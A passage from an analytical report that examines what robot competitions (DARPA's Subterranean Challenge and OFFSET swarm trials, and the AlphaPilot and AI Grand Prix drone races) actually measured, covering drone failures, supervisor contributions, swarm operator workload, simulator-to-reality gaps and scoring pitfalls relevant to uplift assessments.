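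### What the drones contributed

The top three teams scored 64 points in total, none of them for an object found by a drone. MARBLE used only ground robots. CERBERUS's four walking robots reported all 23 of its objects, and CSIRO's drones detected nothing in the scored run. The teams' reports describe five drone flights in that round.

| Team | What happened to the drone | Objects located |
|---|---|---|
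| CERBERUS | Flew up inside the staging area until a safety pilot landed it | 0 |
| CSIRO Data61 | Hovered at its launch point | 0 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, "red" | Hit a walking robot after about 3 minutes | 1 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, "green" | Hit a metal rod after about 5 minutes | 3 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, "blue" | Got stuck and hovered until its battery ran out, after 22 minutes | 3 |

The CERBERUS drone began exploring while still in the area where the crew prepared the robots. The team could not mark that area as off limits in 3D, and had not switched on an older function that would have sent the drone through the gate first. The safety pilot landed the drone, and the team did not use it again.

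CTU-CRAS-NORLAB lost its red drone partly because the team had turned off the function that keeps robots from hitting each other, fearing that they would block one another in narrow corridors. The green drone crashed because its map had lost a thin rod. The map divided space into small cubes and marked a cube as occupied when a laser beam hit something in it. Some beams hit the rod, but others passed beside it and reached the wall behind, so the software marked the same cube as free and planned a path through it.

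The blue drone failed because of an error in state estimation. It flew along a straight corridor with few features, where the laser scans looked much the same from one metre to the next. Its position estimate drifted and distorted the map until every destination appeared blocked.

CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's drones still produced useful results. Together they located five different objects, including the mislabelled mannequin. The supervisor had enough information to score the other four, so the drones may have supplied up to four of the team's seven points. But other robots had also found most of these objects. Only two were found by a single drone and no other robot, so without its drones the team would probably have lost two points at most. The two-point estimate is closer to the idea of uplift, because it counts only what the team would have missed without the drones.

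It is even harder to judge how much CSIRO's drone contributed to its score. A tracked ground robot had carried the drone into the cave section, but the passage ahead was too low for the robot with a drone on its back. The supervisor launched the drone in a small cavern that the team had already explored, just to get it out of the way. The ground robot then drove on and made radio contact with a walking robot that had fallen over deeper in the course. Through that link, CSIRO received the data for its last point, which brought it level with CERBERUS. The drone found no objects, but launching it helped the team score by letting the ground robot continue.

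The course's narrow passages limited the use of drones, so these results don't mean that drones were poor at underground search in general. DARPA had announced that about 65% of the course would have a cross-section under 5 square metres, and CSIRO's drone needed a passage two metres wide. After the first practice run, CERBERUS concluded that launching drones from the entrance would be risky and of little value.

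Drones did better where they had more space. *The MRS UAV System* (2020) reports that the Czech team's drones flew through the Pittsburgh mines and returned safely, and that in the power plant they covered up to 100 metres in 200 seconds. Narrow passages had also caused trouble before the final. In a 2019 trial in a Colorado mine, a tunnel narrowed to under two metres within 30 metres of its entrance and stopped CSIRO's drone, according to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021).

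Explorer, CoSTAR and Coordinated Robotics also had drones. Their scores of 17, 13 and 2 do not show what those drones did, because DARPA awarded each point to the team regardless of which robot had seen the object. Testing the flying separately would require drones to search the course on their own. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB flew its drones on the course again after the competition, and Carnegie Mellon University announced that Explorer's drone specialists would stay on to do the same. Such flights can show where a drone can go, but not how many points it would add to a team that also has ground robots.

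### What the supervisor contributed

The supervisor's choices also affected the score. CSIRO's robots sent 203 possible finds to the supervisor during the hour. Only 29 were real objects, and some of those were repeats. If the supervisor had submitted 45 of the 203 at random, about six would have been real. CSIRO's 23 points therefore depended heavily on a person sorting through pictures, as well as on the software that produced them.

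Eleven of MARBLE's 18 points came from the robots' own reports. The supervisor corrected the position for two more and found the remaining five by watching video from the robots. The supervisor also missed three objects that the robots had reported, because he or she was too busy with other tasks. A team with better recognition software and a less attentive supervisor could have earned the same score.

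Supervisors also decided where robots went. CSIRO's software let each robot choose its next task, but the supervisor could favour certain areas, assign a task, set a destination or take over with a joystick. One of its walking robots spent 73% of its time on tasks in areas the supervisor had favoured and about 11% on tasks it chose freely. One tracked robot spent 54% of its time driving to destinations the supervisor had set and another 17% under joystick control. The robots still handled their own footing and steering for most of the run, so it is hard to classify even a single minute as "autonomous" or "supervised".

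Software settings could also disrupt the supervisor's work. CERBERUS had set its gas alarm at half the concentration that DARPA specified, hoping to detect leaks from further away. One robot sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to check them while directing the other robots, and the team scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33. The low threshold probably delayed the team, but it's unclear whether to blame the software or the way the supervisor handled the reports.

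One way to separate the supervisor's contribution from the robots' is to run the same robots with and without a supervisor. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* describes such an experiment, in which members of CSIRO's team recreated the SubT task and compared the two conditions over 16 missions. The scores from the SubT final don't allow this comparison because every physical run included a supervisor.

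### The virtual competition removed the supervisor

In the virtual competition, DARPA's simulator ran the teams' software without human help. Each team chose simulated robots and sensors within a fixed budget, then uploaded one software package per robot. Teams could practise beforehand in other simulated worlds. For the final, the organisers ran each submission three times in each of eight hidden worlds, so each team had 24 runs instead of the single scored run in Kentucky.

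In the virtual competition, a program had to do the supervisor's job of choosing what to report. Every point therefore came from software, which made the score a much cleaner measure of autonomy. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's program ranked possible finds by how many robots agreed on them, how confident the recognition software was, how often the robots had seen the object and how common that type of object was. It saved most of its reports for the last minutes, when it had the most information, but sent some earlier in case the radio link failed.

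Team Dynamo won with 223 points and received $750,000, according to Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB scored 215 and Coordinated Robotics 212. Petrlík and colleagues list the results for each world, which give a different picture from the totals. The organisers built four of the eight worlds from tiles, ready-made sections of tunnel or cave that teams had already met in practice and qualifying. The other four were models of the Pittsburgh mine, the power plant, a narrow cave and the Kentucky course, and did not use those tiles.

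| Team | Four worlds built from familiar tiles | Four other worlds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamo | 165 | 58 | 223 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 151 | 64 | 215 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 138 | 74 | 212 |

The order of the three teams reverses when the worlds are built from unfamiliar parts, with Dynamo falling from first to last. Dynamo may have fitted its software more closely to the tiles, or the other two teams, which also competed in the physical events, may have learned from the real sites. The differences are also small enough that chance may have played a part. The ranking therefore depended on how many of the eight worlds used familiar parts. An uplift assessment that built its unseen courses only from practice parts could miss this difference.

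The physical competition tested things that the simulator left out or made easier. Propeller vibration did not affect the simulated motion sensors, and the simulation ran slowly enough to give the robots almost unlimited computing time. On each real drone, one small computer had to handle flying, mapping and object recognition at once. The real course also had debris, and in CSIRO's second practice run a drone sucked some in and crashed soon after take-off.

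The simulated worlds were also much larger, which suited drones. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB entered five drones and two ground robots, which it used mainly to drop radio relays. One of its drones flew 3,560 metres in a single virtual run, while its three real drones together covered 492 metres in Kentucky. The virtual competition was therefore a better test of how well software could plan a large search than the physical one, which mainly tested whether the machines could survive it. Success in the simulator alone does not show that the same software would fly a real drone well.

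Even in the simulator, each robot's contribution was hard to measure. Petrlík and colleagues counted each drone's successful reports, but found that the counts depended mostly on launch order, because the early drones found the easy objects and left fewer for the rest. A drone with few points might have had exactly the same software as the one with the most. But because the whole team was software, the organisers could have rerun the same submission without one drone and measured how much the score fell. In a real cavern, that test would have required another hour on the course for every robot removed, with the obstacles reset and the damaged machines repaired each time.

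## How did OFFSET test a swarm and the person commanding it?

In OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), DARPA wanted swarms of up to 250 robots, far more than the handful a supervisor directed in the Subterranean Challenge. The two lead contractors each tried to put a whole swarm under one commander. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reported the first measurements of how such a commander coped with a large real swarm outdoors.

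DARPA planned to reach 250 robots in three steps, according to Defense One's *DARPA fast tracks drone swarm tech to fight with combat units* (2017). In the first, 50 robots would cover two city blocks for 15 to 30 minutes. In the second, 100 robots would cover four blocks for one to two hours, and in the third, 250 robots would cover eight blocks for four to six hours.

The two lead contractors, or integrators, were Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN. Each built a complete system of robots, software and a commander's display. Smaller groups joined for "sprints", short projects that each added one thing, such as better autonomy software or a new kind of drone. DARPA (2016) planned a field trial every six months. The sixth and last trial, in November 2021 at the Fort Campbell army base, was called FX-6 because the numbering began at zero and FX-5 never happened.

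The sites were mock towns the army uses for training. DARPA put up printed square tags to represent objects the robots had to find. Some tags had radio beacons that could disable a nearby robot until a "medic" beacon revived it, so the swarms suffered simulated losses as well as real ones.

### From 250 planned robots to 74 launched

The most detailed figures come from Raytheon BBN's team, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT. Adams and both co-authors were on that team, so they had helped build the swarm they measured.

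Brown and Adams (2023) report in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that the team meant to bring at least 250 robots to the final but had 183 (139 drones and 44 ground robots). On 16 November, the day for invited visitors, the team put 91 robots in the launch area and launched 74 of them at least once. That is 81% of those in the launch area, 40% of the fleet and 30% of the original goal. The team had planned to put out every working robot that day, which suggests that about half the fleet was not ready, although the team managed 140 two days later.

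Public accounts tend to use the larger numbers. DARPA says more than 300 platforms operated together in the final. In a joint shift on 18 November, Raytheon BBN's team had 140 real robots in the launch area and Northrop Grumman's had 181, or 321 in total. But Adams and colleagues, who were on Raytheon BBN's team, report that it deployed only 110 of its 190 robots (140 real and 50 virtual) in that shift.

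The number of robots that kept working is harder to determine. On 16 November, the number of active robots fell steeply soon after launch, and most of the drones were back within 15 minutes. Some had met a hostile tag, some had finished their task, and some were low on battery. Attrition, the share of launched robots that drop out, mixes these causes. If 60 drones take off and 20 are still active after 15 minutes, the swarm has lost 40 drones, or two-thirds. But if tags stopped 25 of those 40 and 10 had finished their task, only five failed. To measure reliability, an organiser has to log the reason for every loss, and the published accounts of OFFSET don't break the losses down this way.

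### How many robots did one person supervise?

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a plain yes. On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different robots over two hours. This total includes virtual robots, which the team added partway through and which looked much like real ones on the commander's display. Virtual robots can't block each other or fail to take off, so the 74 real robots are the better measure.

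Both totals count every robot used during the shift. A commander who launches 40 drones, then another 40 after the first 40 land, has deployed 80 but never supervised more than 40 at once. The difference matters because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports a higher figure of 130 real and 30 simulated drones for a single Raytheon operator. Adams and colleagues' published shift records for 11 to 18 November show no shift in which one commander had that many real robots. The closest is the joint shift, with 140 robots and two commanders.

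The number of robots is also a poor measure of how much work the person did. The commander opened the 16 November shift with a prepared plan of eight tasks, each for a group of robots. Software chose which robots to send, and each robot planned its own route. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes an older way of thinking about the operator's workload, based on how long a robot can work before it needs attention again. If each robot takes one minute of attention and then works alone for nine, one person can look after about ten. If faults cut the nine minutes to four, the same person can look after only five. The number of robots one person can look after therefore depends on the robots' reliability as well as the person's ability.

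It also leaves out the rest of the crew. One person commanded the swarm, while others swapped batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the software that passed on commands and carried the medic beacon through the launch area.

### Estimating workload from heartbeat and voice

At Fort Campbell, the commander wore a virtual reality headset, a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate four kinds of workload: cognitive, physical, auditory and speech. A fifth kind, visual workload, required an eye tracker, which could not be worn with the headset. The researchers filled in an average value from a model of a simpler task, and did the same for speech when the microphone data was missing. They then put the total on a scale from 0 to 100:

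workload = 100 × (measured parts + filled-in parts) ÷ 70.4

where 70.4 is the highest total in the model. If the measured parts come to 25 and the filled-in parts to 10, the workload is 49.7. The researchers counted 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

Filling in the visual part of the workload estimate was a serious compromise, because commanding a swarm in virtual reality is largely a visual task. One of the two commanders later attributed 35% of the workload to vision, the largest share. The visual part of the estimate stayed the same even when a commander was searching the display for missing robots. The noise meter also malfunctioned in every shift. In the five shifts with any good readings, only 22% of the data was usable, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values around the average. The software had been trained on a laboratory task in which one person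 supervised one simulated aircraft.

In a laboratory, researchers can check such estimates against a known workload. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), 64 people each completed seven blocks of simulated supervision, and the experimenters set the workload of every block in advance. At Fort Campbell, nobody knew the true workload, so the main check was to have the commanders rate their own workload from 1 to 7 about every ten minutes.

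### Overload did not follow the size of the swarm

Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable workload estimates (3.1%) were in the overload range, and none were in the underload range. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Rain had moved four of the shifts to a hotel conference room, where the commanders used only virtual robots. Without those four shifts, the overload share was 2.9%.

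The table shows the three shifts with the highest share of overload and the shift with the most real robots. The commanders' own ratings are on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Shift, November 2021 | Real robots | Virtual robots | Estimates in overload | Commander's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00, hotel room | 0 | 26 | 9.5% | 22 |
| 16th, 10:00, invited visitors | 91 | 30 | 7.7% | 44 |
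| 17th, 12:00, high wind | 81 in the last half-hour | Up to 125 | 6.1% | 33 |
| 18th, 13:30, two commanders | 140 | 50 | 0% (one commander measured) | 38 |

The shift with the highest share of overload used 26 virtual robots in a hotel. It also had the highest average estimate and the lowest average rating from the commander. Across all twelve shifts, the estimates and ratings show almost no correlation (r ≈ −0.1). They tended to rise together for one commander (five shifts) and moved in opposite directions for the other (seven shifts), though with so few shifts either pattern could be chance. The ratings give little support to the 3.1% figure.

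Stress also affected the estimates. DARPA invited 35 observers to the final, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*. Shortly before the visitors' shift, the commander gave the maximum rating for stress. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16% of the estimates were in overload, compared with 5% afterwards. The commander was also launching as many robots as possible in that period, so the effects of the audience and the work can't be separated. At the start, the software estimated physical workload at 61 out of 100, while the commander rated it 18. Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to stress, because the physical estimate relies on heart rate and breathing.

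The longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on 17 November, when the team had tasked only two real drones and the commander was trying to get the system working again after network failures. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 18 volunteers. Their heart rate and skin response rose when a task ran into trouble and they had to direct the robots to look for alternatives, but stayed fairly stable when the robots needed little help. The number of faults may therefore predict a commander's workload better than the number of robots does.

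### Hardware failures and autonomy failures

The two papers on Raytheon BBN's swarm describe many failures but count only some of them.

| Problem | What the papers record | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 17 of 91 robots never launched on 16 November; on 18 November, one of five drones took off when commanded | Unclear; the network was failing on the 18th |
| Blocked routes | 241 blockages of up to a minute in the first hour on 16 November, 195 of them under 30 seconds, and very few longer ones | Mostly autonomy, made worse by GPS error and a crowded launch area |
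| Communications | Network trouble for the first 90 minutes on 17 November; three restarts on 18 November | Network equipment |
| Battery | Flights of 10 to 20 minutes; no count of failures | Hardware |
| Wind | Older drones fell from the sky on 17 November; no count | Disputed |
| Collision | No count | – |

The falling drones show how hard it can be to separate hardware from autonomy. The team's main theory is that the wind tilted the drones past a limit set in their software, and they stopped correcting. A badly configured air-pressure sensor or a hardware fault could also have caused the falls. The tilt limit and the sensor configuration are both settings, which the team could have fixed without buying better drones.

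The software that assigned tasks sometimes mixed real and virtual robots. At one point a commander had to pick out the virtual drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. The commander described such periods as being "red lined". This autonomy failure took up the commander's attention without disabling any robot, so a test that counted only lost robots would have missed it.

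A count of blockages can be misleading because it leaves out how long each one lasts. A drone stuck once for ten minutes adds less to the count than a drone that stops four times for ten seconds each. Before the final, Brown and Adams simulated 60 drones taking off at Fort Campbell with different distances between them. Spacing the drones two metres apart produced the fewest blockages, but more total blocked time than spacing them four or five metres apart. Brown and Adams therefore recommend measuring total blocked time as well as the count.

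### What the demonstrations could establish

The 16 November shift shows that one trained person, with a support crew, can launch and direct 74 real robots over two hours. It does not show that a soldier could do the same after a week's training, because both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its display for several hours a week. It also does not show how well the swarm did its job. Adams and colleagues report that the commander completed the missions, but they count commands, active robots and blockages, not the share of tags found or tasks completed.

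The series is much weaker evidence that the swarms improved. Raytheon BBN's team used up to 85 real robots in the third experiment and up to 110 in the fourth, and had 183 for the final. Some of that growth came from buying more robots, including new models. The fourth site covered about 200,000 square metres, and the last covered about half that, with buildings closer together. DARPA also added more tags that could put robots out of action. As in FLA, there was no fixed reference course, so nobody can separate software progress from changes in difficulty.

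Realistic exercises are better than controlled tests at exposing faults nobody thought to test for. In the field, Walker and colleagues repeatedly saw a single failure take up so much of the commander's attention that it affected the whole mission, although they note that researchers often praise swarms for being able to carry on when individual robots fail. Cold weather in the third experiment also made the commander's hand controllers unreliable, so at Fort Campbell the team kept them warm inside clothing. A study with a fixed list of tasks in a heated laboratory would probably have found neither problem. DARPA wanted this kind of pressure. Its program manager, Timothy Chung, said in a DARPA announcement (2019) that the pace of the experiments required teams to take risks.

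Each sprint added a distinct part to an existing system, so a team could have tested that part fairly under realistic conditions by running the swarm with and without it, in random order, on one fixed layout. DARPA lists what three sprint teams demonstrated at the final, including a carrier that could launch, recover and charge up to 80 drones, but not how much any of these additions improved a swarm's results. Raytheon BBN's team had 20 shifts at Fort Campbell. Ten shifts with a new part and ten without would have given an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, so only a large improvement would have been likely to show up.

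## Does success in a simulator predict success in the air?

A field exercise like OFFSET's needs a mock town and a large crew, so its organisers can repeat it only a few times. A simulated flight costs almost nothing to repeat. Two racing contests used simulators to help decide which teams would fly real, identical drones. AlphaPilot cut 424 teams to nine in 2019, and the AI Grand Prix cut about 3,000 to 15 in 2026.

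Both organisers expected teams that did well in a virtual qualifier, a round flown in a simulator, to do well in the air too. The results support this only weakly. Some of the chosen teams learned to fly a real course, but neither organiser published the figures needed to check whether teams that ranked higher in the simulator also flew better.

### How AlphaPilot chose nine teams

Lockheed Martin's challenge page describes three qualifying tests. In the first, judges marked written answers and a short video about each team's experience, cohesion and resources. In the second, the team's software had to find the opening of a racing gate in photographs. In the third, it had to fly a simulated drone through 11 gates on a course of about 240 metres. A two-page technical report made up 30% of the score for each of the last two tests. If the three tests counted equally, simulated flying was worth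 less than a quarter of the total, so the nine finalists were not necessarily the nine best in the simulator.

Guerra, Tal and colleagues (2019), in *FlightGoggles*, describe the simulator and analyse the 20 best entries. Each run earned

score = 10 × gates passed in order − time in seconds

but a crash or a timeout scored zero. A drone that passed all 11 gates in 20 seconds would earn 90 points. The organisers flew each entry on 25 versions of the course, moving the gates by amounts that the teams did not know in advance. They then averaged the best five scores and ignored the other 20.

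The top team averaged 91.4 points, which means it finished in about 18.6 seconds at an average of roughly 13 metres per second. But the 20 best teams finished only 215 of their 500 runs (43%), and just one team finished all 25 of its runs. Guerra and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged teams to take risks. One team that finished only four runs scored 57.3, while another with at least five slower finishes scored 56.3.

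The simulator also let teams avoid finding the gates in camera images, one of the hardest parts of a real race. It gave their software the exact positions of the gates' infrared beacons in the camera's view. All 20 teams used the beacons, and 15 of them, including the four highest scorers, did not use the simulated camera at all. The photograph test covered finding gates in images, but with at most one gate in each picture and no need to steer.

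### Why the best of many attempts overstates reliability

Suppose a team's software finishes a course 20% of the time, and the team can try ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one finish is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 0.89

or 89%. If a leaderboard shows only the best attempt, this software looks as though it can fly the course, although it crashes four times out of five.

This can also put teams in the wrong order. Suppose one program always finishes in 20 seconds, while another finishes in 15 seconds on 20% of its attempts and crashes on the rest. After ten attempts each, the second has an 89% chance of leading the table. If each then flew a real drone once with the same reliability, the first would win 80% of the time.

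AlphaPilot's rule of averaging five runs out of 25 reduced this problem but did not remove it. Software with a 20% success rate has a 58% chance of finishing at least five of 25 runs. If it does, it scores the same as software that flies at the same speed and never crashes. But the organisers fixed the number of runs and recorded the failures, so the success rates are available.

In an uplift assessment, best-of-many scoring could make an AI model look more helpful than it was. Suppose pairs of students with the model make 20 attempts each because it speeds up their editing, while pairs without it make five. If everyone's software finishes 20% of the time, about 99% of the pairs with the model will record at least one finish, compared with 67% of those without it, even though the software is equally unreliable in both groups. Faster editing may be valuable, but it's a different benefit from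 better flying. To measure the flying, an assessor can have every pair submit a final version, fly each one the same number of times and count every run.

### AlphaPilot's finalists in the air

The nine teams received a standard drone about 70 centimetres across, with thrust equal to 1.4 times its weight. They competed in three races, and the best six went on to a championship. The organisers had planned courses of about 300 metres, with up to three laps, but Foehn and colleagues report that technical difficulties reduced the championship course to a single pass through five gates over 74 metres.

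*The Artificial Intelligence behind the winning entry* (De Wagter, Sheth and colleagues, 2021) reports that KAIST, from South Korea, won the first race, in Orlando, with only two gates passed. De Wagter and Sheth's team, MAVLab from Delft University of Technology, passed none. MAVLab had trained its gate detector on images taken in ordinary light, and the show lighting at the race overexposed the gates.

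MAVLab's drone flew the whole course at the second race, in Washington, and won the championship in Austin in 12 seconds. It averaged 6.75 metres per second and peaked at 9.19. These speeds come from the drone's own position estimates, because the race had no external tracking system. Foehn and colleagues, whose Zurich team came second, report that only three teams completed the course.

They also give their drone's time as 11.36 seconds, which would have beaten MAVLab's winning time, but Lockheed Martin lists Zurich's best time as 15 seconds. The faster time may come from a flight that did not count or from a different way of timing, but neither source explains the difference.

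Even so, AlphaPilot's winner was much faster than earlier winners of the drone races that the robotics conference IROS had held since 2016. The table combines figures from De Wagter and colleagues, Lockheed Martin and *Autonomous Drone Racing*.

| Race | Best result | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| IROS 2016 | 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds | 0.6 m/s |
| IROS 2017 | 9 of 13 gates in over 3 minutes | Not given |
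| IROS 2018 | Not given | 2.5 m/s |
| AlphaPilot 2019, winning drone | Whole 74-metre course in 12 seconds | 6.75 m/s |
| AlphaPilot 2019, human pilot | Same course in 6.9 seconds | About 10.7 m/s (course length ÷ time) |

The comparison is rough, since the courses differed and IROS teams brought their own drones. It also understates what the software of the time could do on a familiar track. De Wagter and colleagues mention a drone from about 2017 that lost to an expert pilot by only a few seconds on its builders' own track. They attribute the slower contest flights to unfamiliar halls, limited time for adjustments, gates slightly off their mapped positions, and lighting chosen for spectators.

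After the championship, MAVLab raced against a human baseline, the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher, who flew the same type of drone by remote control. Kocher finished in 6.9 seconds and MAVLab's best time was 11.5 seconds, according to Lockheed Martin. *Autonomous Drone Racing* gives Kocher's time as 6 seconds, so the exact margin is uncertain, but he clearly won. MAVLab's first flight of the match ended in the first gate because the organisers had moved the starting position by more than half the distance to that gate.

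AlphaPilot's real races also let teams benefit from a lucky attempt, since each team had three attempts and could change its software between them. Foehn and colleagues report that their drone's success rate was 100% at 5 metres per second and 60% at 8. At those rates, a team that flew once at the safe speed and twice at the fast one would be almost sure to finish and would have an 84% chance of at least one fast time (1 − 0.4²). With only one attempt, choosing the fast speed would mean a 40% risk of recording no time.

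### Where the simulator misled the teams

The finalists developed their software mainly on another simulator, which became available only a few weeks before the first race. Its images could arrive up to half a second late, a longer delay than on the real drone, and its model of the drone's movements was inaccurate. De Wagter and colleagues report a substantial simulation-to-reality gap, which is the difference between how software performs in a simulator and on a real drone.

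The teams had few chances to close that gap through test flights. MAVLab tuned its controls using recordings of 60 flights, each 5 to 15 seconds long, that other people flew for it. The test track was about 60% smaller than the race courses, and the air density was different. Hovering took 67% of full throttle at sea level and 73% in the thinner air of Littleton, Colorado. On the day before a race, the team had an hour with one drone, enough for two to seven short flights. It never tested the other four drones it might race.

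MAVLab's simulated tests show how a missing detail can make a useful change look harmful. An early version of its controller finished 8 of 10 simulated runs. The team then added a full-throttle take-off, and the new version finished only 6 of 10, with slightly faster times. The difference could easily be chance, but a team relying on the simulator would have had little reason to keep the change. On the real drone, it saved up to a second and a half, a large gain in a race that MAVLab won in 12 seconds. The saving came from no longer having to wait for the drone's height sensor to start, a delay that the simulator did not include.

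The team kept the new take-off and made the controller safer in other ways. They lined the drone up with each gate earlier, which raised the success rate to 9 out of 10. They then let the drone speed up when it was well aligned and slow down when it was uncertain. The final version finished all 10 runs, and its average speed rose from 4.7 to 5.4 metres per second. That success rate applies to one simulated track, which had none of the lighting problems that had stopped the drone in Orlando.

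Simulation was more useful for finding out how much error the software could tolerate. When De Wagter and colleagues moved the gates 3 metres from their positions on the drone's map, the drone still finished the course. When they moved the gates 5 metres, on a track where gates were about 12 metres apart, it finished 6 of 10 runs. The drone also finished with its camera pointing 10 degrees off to one side, which helped the team justify using one average camera calibration for every drone. The team needed to do this because it had little time to calibrate each drone and a repair could change the camera's alignment.

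MAVLab trained its gate detector on real images, and the training set grew to 2,336 hand-labelled images from seven places. The team later tested each version of the detector on images from the winning flight, measuring how closely the detected gate area matched the true one. The match improved from 70% for the version used in Orlando to 87% for the championship version. The last and largest improvement came after the team added images from the Austin hall and artificial motion blur to the training data.

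MAVLab cleared no gates in Orlando but won in Austin the same season. The first result would have been a poor guide to the second, even though both were real races with the same type of drone. Predicting race results from simulator rank is harder, because the software must move to a real drone and the team will keep working on it for weeks before the race.

### Two virtual rounds in the AI Grand Prix

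The AI Grand Prix simulator did not give teams the beacon shortcut that AlphaPilot's simulator had offered. Under its technical specification (AI Grand Prix, 2026), the software received 30 images a second from one forward-facing camera, along with readings of orientation, acceleration and rotation, but no GPS or global position. The simulated drone's body was 28 centimetres wide, and it had to pass through gate openings 1.5 metres wide. A run could last up to eight minutes, and any human input during a timed run led to disqualification.

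The first round checked that the software could complete a course with a few highlighted gates in a plain setting. The second used a harder course in a 3D scan of a real place. Neither round had wind, and the simulated camera had no lens distortion. In each round, every team flew the same course with the same physics and conditions.

According to the AI Grand Prix's FAQ, teams could attempt the course at any time during the qualifying period, and the teams with the fastest valid times advanced. A valid run had to pass every gate, and its time was then "locked". This could mean that the first complete run was final, or just that the clock stopped at the last gate. Under either reading, a team that crashed lost only the time it took to try again. Teams could also download the simulator with the course included and practise on the layout that decided their rank.

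The virtual rank in the AI Grand Prix is weaker evidence of general flying ability than AlphaPilot's simulator score was. AlphaPilot teams' software had to handle 25 sets of gate positions that the teams had not seen, while a team in the AI Grand Prix could adjust its software to a single layout until one run went well. The AI Grand Prix also had no fixed number of attempts, so the winning times do not show how often each team's software failed.

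One team says it deliberately gave up some of this advantage. *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* (Troha, 2026) describes AI of Sauron, a team of Georgia Tech students and alumni. Many competitors trained their software by trial and error in the simulator, but AI of Sauron wrote separate programs for perception, state estimation and control because its members expected this to be safer on a real drone. The team completed a lap in about 17 seconds in the second round and ranked seventh of roughly 3,000 teams.

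Brian Epstein, a member of the team, expected the real drone to provide a camera picture, its rate of rotation and the direction of "down". The simulator's specification also lists the drone's speed. If the simulator did supply speed, teams that relied on that reading would have had to estimate speed themselves on real drones.

### Four drones per team in California

In September, each team that reached California received four identical drones. The teams had a few days to prepare them before the races on 20 and 21 September, in which the drones had to fly two laps of a course in a warehouse. A team that put all four out of action was eliminated.

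Because of the limit, crashes reduced how much a team could fly. If every crash destroys a drone, a team whose software crashes on half its flights will lose its fourth drone after eight flights on average. A team that crashes on one flight in ten will get about 40 flights, which give it far more chances to improve its software before the race.

Brejlová reports that a team from Kazakhstan sent its drone off at full speed and it crashed into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team Remānguys flew slowly, finding one gate and steering through it before looking for the next. Remānguys came ninth of 15, and the top ten qualified for the final.

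Remānguys flew cautiously but still had only two of its four drones left working. The rules allowed the team to repair those two with spare parts but not to build another. Brejlová does not say what caused the losses or where the Kazakh team finished, and that team may have flown better with its other drones. The two accounts show that a slow drone could advance and that a fast one could fail immediately, but not how often either happened.

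The change in rules could have reordered the teams even with a perfect simulator. In the virtual rounds, a team needed one very fast run and could crash as often as it liked. In California, it had to protect four drones and finish in the top two-thirds, so the risky flying that worked best in the virtual rounds became a poor strategy. If a team near the top of the virtual table did badly in California, an observer could not tell from its rank alone whether the simulator was inaccurate or the team had kept taking too many risks.

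The Ohio final was planned for November, but as of early December it is unconfirmed whether it took place or what the result was. Drone Champions League's *News & Press* announced it as a live head-to-head race, so each drone might also have to deal with opponents. The AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* allowed finalists to practise and refine their code on the final course, which makes the final a test of tuning to a known track.

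### Only the top teams ever flew

To check whether simulator rank predicts rank in flight, an analyst needs both ranks for the same teams, but the published accounts of AlphaPilot and the AI Grand Prix don't give both for any named team. Guerra and colleagues made the AlphaPilot simulator entries anonymous, so nobody can match their table to the finalists. The AI Grand Prix accounts give only the virtual rank for AI of Sauron and only the California rank for the Czech team.

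Even complete tables might not settle the question, because the teams that flew were so similar in rank. Only 2% of AlphaPilot's entrants and 0.5% of the AI Grand Prix's reached the real drones. Suppose simulator scores and real results had a correlation of 0.7 across all 3,000 teams. If both followed a bell curve, the correlation among the top 15 would be only about 0.3. With 15 teams, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.5 to pass the usual 5% test for chance. An analyst could therefore find no clear link between simulator rank and flight rank in California, even if the simulator was good at separating strong teams from weak ones.

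Even if all 15 teams had flown the real course well, that would not have shown that the virtual qualifier was good at choosing teams. Teams that ranked 100th or 500th might have flown it just as well after several days with real drones, but neither contest gave such teams a chance to try. AlphaPilot's finalists had also impressed judges with their experience and resources, which may have helped them in the air as much as the skills their simulator scores measured.

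An organiser could learn much more about whether simulator results predict real flights by reserving some places on real drones for teams drawn at random from everyone who completed the virtual course. If ten places went to the fastest teams and five to the draw, for example, simulator scores would cover a far wider range, making any link to real performance easier to see. Each team would also have to fly the same final version of its software in the simulator and on the drone, as Bahnam and colleagues did when they compared MonoRace's simulated and real runs. Otherwise, days of extra work on site could hide the gap between simulated and real performance.

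## What did Swift's wins over human champions measure?

Swift, a racing system from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs, learned to fly in a simulator, which its developers then corrected using less than a minute of recorded flight. In June 2022, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion drone pilots. The races are good evidence that it could fly one carefully measured track as fast as the best humans. They are weaker evidence that it would usually beat those pilots, and we can learn little from them about how it would fly elsewhere or how hard it was to build.

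### How Swift flew a lap

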